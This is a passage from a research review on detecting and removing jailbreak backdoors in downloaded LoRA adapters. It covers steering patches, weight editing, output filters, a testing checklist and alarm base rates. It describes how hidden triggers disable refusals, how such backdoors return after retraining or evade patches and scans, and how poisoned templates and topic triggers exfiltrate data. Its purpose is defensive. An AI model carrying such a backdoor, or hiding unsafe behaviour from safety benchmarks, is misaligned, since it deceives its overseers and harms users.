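LoRA-Patch, by Huo and colleagues, relies on their finding that backdoored adapters turn the refusal direction away from where it lies in the base model. It computes that direction in the base model and again with the adapter attached, using harmful and harmless prompts but no trigger. While the model runs, the patch then changes the activations h in the last eight layers:

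h′ = h + αb + βo

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's direction at right angles to b. The constants α and β set the strength of each push. The patch adds a fixed push to every prompt, mostly towards refusing, and leaves the adapter file unchanged.

The table gives averages over five kinds of jailbreak backdoor.

| Base model | Adapter's task | Triggered compliance, before → after (%) | Task accuracy, before → after (%) |
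|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | maths | 76.8 → 39.0 | 72.3 → 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths | 73.7 → 40.2 | 70.6 → 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B | maths | 78.2 → 50.1 | 59.7 → 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | commonsense | 73.5 → 42.0 | 82.4 → 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | commonsense | 75.4 → 60.4 | 79.7 → 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B | commonsense | 78.6 → 71.1 | 80.2 → 79.9 |

The patch leaves much of the switch working, but it does little damage to an adapter's skill. The accuracy of clean maths adapters changed by −0.3, +0.7 and −1.7 points on the three models. The largest change is about five answers if the test had 300 questions, which seems likely from the percentages.

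In the toy model, a fixed push strong enough to make the model refuse the triggered harmful request would also make it refuse the harmless one. The model refused only when refusal strength was above 1. The triggered harmful request was at −1, so the push would have to add more than 2. The untriggered harmless request was at 0.18, so adding anything over 0.82 would make the model refuse it too. Real models evidently leave more room for such a push, since the patch blocked many triggered requests without ruining the model's maths. But the toy model gives reason to measure the untriggered compliance rate and the share of harmless requests that the patched model refuses, and Huo and colleagues report neither. A maths test would be unlikely to reveal that a model had started refusing innocent questions about medicines or computer security.

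The main results may understate how well the method can work. When the team used general instructions instead of maths problems as the harmless prompts, the average triggered success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 39% to 23%, and accuracy improved slightly. The method is also sensitive to which layers are steered. Steering the early layers gave a triggered success rate of 100% and a maths accuracy of zero. A model that can't do any maths is unlikely to be giving competent harmful advice, so the scoring probably counts almost any reply that is not a refusal as a success.

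The patch was also less effective on adapters trained to account for it. After patching, their average triggered rate was 62%, compared with 35% for ordinary backdoored adapters.

Harabor and colleagues had less success with steering in their November 2026 experiments on 16 backdoored models. They built one direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect hidden behaviours, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but users would not normally know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking some of them.

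That result covers only one way of choosing the steering direction, so it doesn't rule out trigger-free steering in general. LoRA-Patch has an advantage because the behaviour it has to restore is known in advance. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers, which is a reason to give less weight to the unchanged commonsense scores in the table.

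### Editing or outweighing the adapter

Another approach is to cut the backdoor out of the adapter's weights. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, compare each matrix's contribution for the same prompts with and without a harmless polite phrase at the end. They find u, the main direction in which the contribution changes, and remove it from B:

B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

A polite phrase can stand in for the trigger because B strengthens some output patterns much more than others, so almost any change in the input comes out mostly along B's strongest pattern. The backdoor in these adapters also depended on that pattern. Removing the pattern cut the success rate of the planted behaviour from 60.4% to zero, and from 70.3% to zero in a larger test of 1,000 prompts.

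The method was tested on backdoors that make a model write malicious commands or links, not on ones that make it stop refusing. It also assumes that the strongest pattern in the adapter belongs to the backdoor, but in a capable medical adapter that pattern might come from the medical training. Fu and Gao's theory predicts that the method will fail when an adapter spreads the backdoor evenly over several patterns, and they found such a case in one of the models they tested.

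The paper's title refers to the return of the backdoors after further training. One pass over a handful of backdoor examples brought most of the suppressed backdoors back to a success rate of between 92% and 100%. This included adapters treated with LoRA-Patch, which is unsurprising because the patch never changes the weights. The finding matters to people who plan to keep training a cleaned adapter on data from strangers, and much less to those who only run it. Even for the first group, the leftover traces add little risk, because the same examples planted the backdoor in a clean base model after two passes, only one more than the cleaned adapters needed.

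Removing a backdoor can also weaken refusals. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found that the direction associated with a backdoor overlapped with several refusal directions, and that deleting it from a Qwen model made the model more likely to give harmful answers. Their method therefore holds four refusal directions fixed while it removes the backdoor, but it requires the trigger. Their example was a backdoor that changed the tone of replies. A jailbreak switch acts on refusals directly, so the overlap could well be greater. Anyone who edits the weights should measure again how often the model gives harmful answers without the trigger.

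BEEAR (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tries to work without knowing the trigger. It searches for small changes to the model's internal representations that bring out unwanted replies, then trains the model to respond safely even with those changes in place. In principle this suits a jailbreak switch, because the defender only needs to know what a bad reply looks like. But Kim and colleagues say the results of BEEAR and CROW vary with the model and the attack. The defence comparisons by Li, Obidov and Huo and their colleagues did not include BEEAR, so they provide no evidence that it works on these adapters.

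A user could instead merge in a second adapter, trained to refuse harmful requests, to counteract the backdoor. Merging leaves the backdoor's changes to the model in place, so the safety adapter would have to outweigh them on every triggered request.

Obliviate, which trains a defensive adapter to suppress backdoors, had almost no effect on jailbreaking in the LoRAScan comparison. The triggered jailbreak rate stayed between 86% and 88% on DeepSeek, Llama-3, OpenChat and Vicuna. But Obliviate is meant for a trusted adapter on a backdoored base model, the reverse of the problem here. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) also deals with backdoors in the base weights, and its proposed training method doesn't address backdoors that come from a downloaded adapter.

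### Filtering the replies

An independent output filter removes the need to find the trigger. It is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads each reply before the user sees it and blocks harmful ones. Instructions for making a weapon are equally harmful with or without a secret phrase in the request, so the filter can judge the text without knowing why the chat model wrote it. The adapter can't switch the filter off because the filter has its own weights.

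Suppose the filter catches nine in ten harmful answers. A model with a triggered rate of 88% and an untriggered rate of 3% would deliver harmful answers to 8.8% of requests with the trigger and 0.3% without it. The filter gives the same protection against jailbreak prompts and accidental loss of refusals. It leaves the adapter's skill unchanged, but it will block some harmless replies. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a service that generates 100,000 harmless replies a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them.

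The filter has to be separate from the adapted model. To save memory, an operator might ask the same chat model, with the adapter still attached, whether its own reply was safe. If that check includes the user's request, it also includes the trigger, which could activate the switch during the check.

A filter can also help expose the switch. A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests should rarely set off the filter, so a run of blocked replies is a reason to inspect the requests that caused them.

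The case for filters rests mainly on this reasoning, because the comparisons of LoRAScan, LoRA-Patch and the BackdoorLLM defences did not test a filter for harmful replies. Fu and Gao used a filter that examines the structure of generated code, and it stopped every disguised malicious command in their tests. However, recognising a known type of command is a much narrower task than recognising harmful advice on any subject.

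A filter will miss harm that isn't visible in any single reply, such as a dangerous plan spread over several innocent-looking answers. It will also miss harm outside the categories it was built for. Most safety filters would not block an answer that praises a company or slants a political question. The adapter's author controls how triggered answers are written, and could try to make them pass a widely used filter.

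A text filter is not enough for an agent that can send emails or run commands, because the harm may happen before the model writes any reply. The filter has to check each action before the agent carries it out. Even then, it may miss an action that looks ordinary out of context, as four guardrail models did when Boisvert and colleagues tested them on agents leaking user data. Limiting which files and tools the model can reach protects the operator even when the filter misjudges an action.

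## How should an adapter be tested before it is loaded?

A few hours of testing can rule out many problems with a downloaded adapter, but no test can prove that it has no jailbreak switch. The steps below begin with checks that must happen before anyone opens the file and end with protection against anything the tests missed.

| Step | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the source and files | the file is the one the publisher released, in a format that can't run code | what the weights do |
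| 2. Measure the base model's refusals | the model refuses reliably without the adapter | everything about the adapter |
| 3. Repeat with the adapter | ordinary refusals are intact | the effect of a trigger |
| 4. Scan the weights | the changes resemble those in known clean adapters | backdoors unlike those used to build the scan |
| 5. Probe for triggers | none of the tested phrases removes refusals | every untested phrase |
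| 6. Test the deployed combination | the results hold for the system people will use | any later change to that system |
| 7. Filter and log replies | the filter has seen little harm so far | harm it can't recognise |

### Source and file format

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that pickle, the default format for PyTorch models, can run an attacker's code as it loads. The safetensors format stores weights without executable code, and its loader rejects a file that contains anything beyond the declared weights, as Düzgün notes. A tester should therefore accept only safetensors files, and should also confirm that the adapter's declared base model is exactly the one in use.

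The download may include a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. A malicious template can add instructions when a certain phrase appears, and these never appear in the chat window, so the template can act as a switch even when the adapter's weights are clean. Using the template from the base model's developer avoids this problem.

The tester should also record the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. In one campaign that Düzgün describes, attackers uploaded models with a hidden program. Days later, they rewrote the templates so that the models asked users to run a command that unpacked the program. A test before the rewrite would not have covered the new templates. An operator could likewise load an untested version of an adapter if their software always fetches the latest copy.

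A digital signature can add evidence of who published the file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) describes signed records of a model's integrity, origin and later changes. At a November conference run by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, Das (2026) pointed out that such records prove who shipped a model but not what its weights do. Das's team had built a 136-kilobyte add-on for a Cisco security model. The add-on responded only to a hidden phrase, and current provenance checks did not detect it.

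### Refusals with and without the adapter

The tester next gives the base model a few hundred harmful requests and records which ones it answers. Without this baseline, they might blame the adapter for weaknesses the base model already had. The requests should come from more than one collection, because the backdoored Llama-2 model that Cao and colleagues tested refused requests similar to its training examples much more reliably than it refused other requests.

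The tester then attaches the adapter and repeats the requests with the same template, settings and scoring. Comparing the replies one by one reveals more than comparing totals. Suppose the base model answers 9 of 300 requests and the adapted model answers 19, including seven of the original nine. The adapter has removed 12 refusals and added two. If it had no real effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. That is a good reason to reject the adapter, whether or not it has a trigger.

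If the adapted model refuses all 300 requests, its true compliance rate on similar requests is probably below 1%. (When a test finds no failures in n tries, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n.) An adapter with a well-made switch would also pass this test. The test is still worth running because it catches openly uncensored adapters and accidental damage, both of which seem to be far more common than switches.

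### Weights and triggers

A weight scan comes next because it is quick and can show which adapters deserve more attention. It needs clean adapters for comparison, ideally with the same base model and rank, because a cutoff that works for one model can fail on another. A tester who has no clean adapters might ask a capable AI agent to inspect the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can identify the unusual edits in a model that researchers backdoored by changing fewer than ten neurons. An adapter may be harder to judge because ordinary training also changes many weights.

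The tester then puts probe phrases before harmful requests and sends them to both the base model and the adapted one. These phrases should include text from the adapter's intended use. The software company Red Hat (2026) reproduced an attack in which an adapter for a drug-research assistant sent confidential data to an outside address. Its trigger was a subject, and ordinary laboratory language set it off. The adapter behaved normally on requests about public information and routine emails. Random phrases would probably have missed this backdoor, but realistic, invented research notes would have had a good chance of exposing it. A jailbreak switch could have a similar trigger, so a tester might put such notes before harmful requests.

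Khobare and Kamble (2026) argue that probing fails because a trigger can generalise beyond any literal string. That is a good argument against searching for one exact phrase, but Lelle's results suggest that generalisation can also help the tester.

### The system people will use

Tests on the adapter alone are easier to interpret, but the service will run it as part of a larger system. Two adapters can remove refusals when combined even if neither does so alone, and a backdoor can depend on the hardware. The tester should therefore repeat the refusal tests and the most relevant probes with the same merged adapters, compressed weights, software and type of processor that the service will use.

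Testing every combination of adapters soon becomes impractical, because ten adapters can form 1,023 combinations, counting each one alone. An operator should therefore allow only a few combinations and block the rest. Red Hat advises against letting a live server load new adapters on request. The vLLM software disables this by default, but if an operator turns it on, someone could add an untested adapter after testing ends.

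Operators should keep an independent output filter and logs in place even if the adapter passes every test. Each log entry should record the adapter's hash so that operators can trace a suspicious reply to the exact file. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm their outputs can cause, which helps even when every detector has missed the switch.

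### How much is an alarm worth?

An alarm from an accurate test can still be wrong most of the time if few adapters have a switch. Let p be the share of adapters with a switch, s the share of those that the test catches, and f the share of clean adapters that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 adapter in 1,000 has a switch, and a test catches 95% of those adapters and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The table shows the expected results of testing 100,000 adapters.

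| | With a switch | Clean | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 99,900 | – |
| Flagged by one test | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Flagged by two overlapping tests | 93 | 999 | 8.5% |

The third row adds a second test of the same quality whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but the two tests together miss about ten switches instead of five. In the last row, the second test has the same overall error rates but repeats half of the first test's false alarms. That overlap cuts the share of alarms that are correct from 69% to less than 9%.

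Real tests tend to make overlapping errors because those errors have common causes. For example, a harmless adapter trained on unusual data may have odd weights and also respond oddly to probes. NIST cites work showing that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the training data without some assumption about the attack. Every detector therefore relies on an assumption, such as that the trigger is fixed or that the backdoor creates an unusually strong pattern. Two detectors that rely on the same assumption are likely to fail on the same adapters.

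A different kind of second test can be much more convincing. Suppose the tester searches for a phrase that repeatedly removes refusals with the adapter but not without it, and finds one for only half of the 95 flagged switches. If the search wrongly confirmed just 1 in 10,000 clean adapters, more than 99% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. The other flagged adapters would remain unresolved, since failing to find a trigger does not clear them.

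The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true share could be much lower. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen its own weight-editing technique used in the wild. If only 1 adapter in 100,000 had a switch, just 2% of the adapters that two independent tests both flagged would have one.

Whether to reject an adapter after a single alarm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If 4.5% of alarms are correct, there are about 21 false alarms for every correct one, so rejection makes sense if using an adapter with a switch would be more than 21 times as bad as giving up a good one. Someone choosing among several similar medical adapters loses almost nothing by taking the next. A hospital that has found only one adapter for a rare language would lose much more by rejecting it, and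 so has reason to investigate further.

For a hub, false alarms also harm the people who publish adapters. In the example, the test would wrongly flag the work of nearly 2,000 honest authors. If a reviewer spent an hour on each alarm, checking all the alarms from one scan of the 100,000 adapters would take about a year of full-time work. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 19 cases out of 20 may also start to dismiss correct alarms.

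### What hubs and official guidance cover

Model hubs mainly check files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file whenever someone changes a repository and warns users about unsafe ones. A file with no badge has not necessarily passed, because the scan may be unfinished or may have failed. The site also shows results from outside scanners, including VirusTotal, which joined in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog, another of these services, examines code in model files because such code is not always malicious.

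These scanners make mistakes even with the threats they are designed to detect. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless, while some malicious ones are unmarked. None of the scans described here tests whether a phrase changes what a model refuses.

Düzgün's scan of 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories on November 26, 2026 has the same limit. It looked for hidden malware and poisoned templates, not learned backdoors, so the five malicious models it found are not an estimate of how many models have such backdoors. The five came from two actors, had 2,428 downloads in total, and were all still online when Düzgün published the results.

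OWASP's guidance in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* goes further than the hubs do. It lists malicious LoRA adapters as a risk and describes a scenario close to a jailbreak switch, in which an attacker removes a model's safety features but trains it to score well on safety benchmarks and respond to narrow triggers. OWASP recommends signatures, file hashes and an inventory of components, as well as red-teaming the model for its planned use. It warns that inspecting a model's files offers little assurance and that attackers can train models to get past published benchmarks.

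This guidance covers behaviour but does not include a procedure for finding an unknown trigger or an error rate that a test should meet. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is more detailed, with 191 testable requirements at three levels of assurance. It covers the model supply chain and model behaviour in separate chapters, which at least makes readers less likely to assume that a signed file is safe.

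NIST also describes a backdoor phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, and says that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but that detecting poisoned models requires new methods. Its suggestions include looking for backdoor features inside the model and detecting triggers during use. NIST notes that most existing backdoor defences were built for image classifiers with fixed triggers, so its recommendations are closer to a research agenda than a test an operator could run today.

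The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and allied agencies published broader advice on AI supply chains, covering data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. TechInformed reports that the agencies acknowledge that language models and agents may raise further security concerns.

### What can each tester afford?

A hobbyist can complete most of the sequence on the computer that runs the model. If the base and adapted models each answer 300 requests with 200-token replies, they produce 120,000 tokens, which takes 40 minutes at 50 tokens per second. Testing both models with each of 20 probe phrases placed before each of 60 requests takes another 40 minutes if replies stop after 50 tokens, which is usually enough to recognise a refusal. The tester can then rerun any suspicious cases at full length.

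The weight scan is harder for a hobbyist, who is unlikely to have suitable clean adapters for comparison. Khobare and Kamble announced an open-source kit for ordinary developers that combines probes with weight checks, but their summary gives no error rates. Someone who is the model's only user could reasonably skip the scan, unless the model reads outside text and can take actions.

A company has more to lose and can afford stricter controls. Red Hat recommends keeping approved adapters in a private store, identifying each by its hash, recording who trained it and on what data, and requiring adversarial tests before release. It stresses that measuring accuracy on the intended task does not test security. Red Hat sells software for enforcing such rules, but most of them can be followed without its products. A company could also train a set of clean adapters to calibrate a weight scan, or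 train its own version of the adapter it wants. Training its own version removes the need to trust a stranger's weights, though poisoned training data could still plant a switch.

A hub can spread the cost of a detector over everyone who uses the site. NIST notes that one method of recognising backdoored models requires training thousands of examples, which is too expensive for most users but might be reasonable for a hub if the detector covers a popular base model. A simple weight scan takes little computing once someone has calibrated it. At one second per adapter, scanning 300,000 adapters would take about three and a half days on a single processor.

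Behavioural tests take far longer at that scale. The hub would need to test each base model only once, but the hobbyist's tests would still take about 40 minutes per adapter, or 200,000 machine-hours for all 300,000. That is roughly 12 weeks of nonstop work for 100 machines, not counting retests when authors update their files. A hub could start with the most downloaded adapters and publish how often they comply without a trigger, beside the same rates for the base models. If it suspects a switch, it would do better to look for a working trigger before removing the adapter, and to show users a provisional warning in the meantime.
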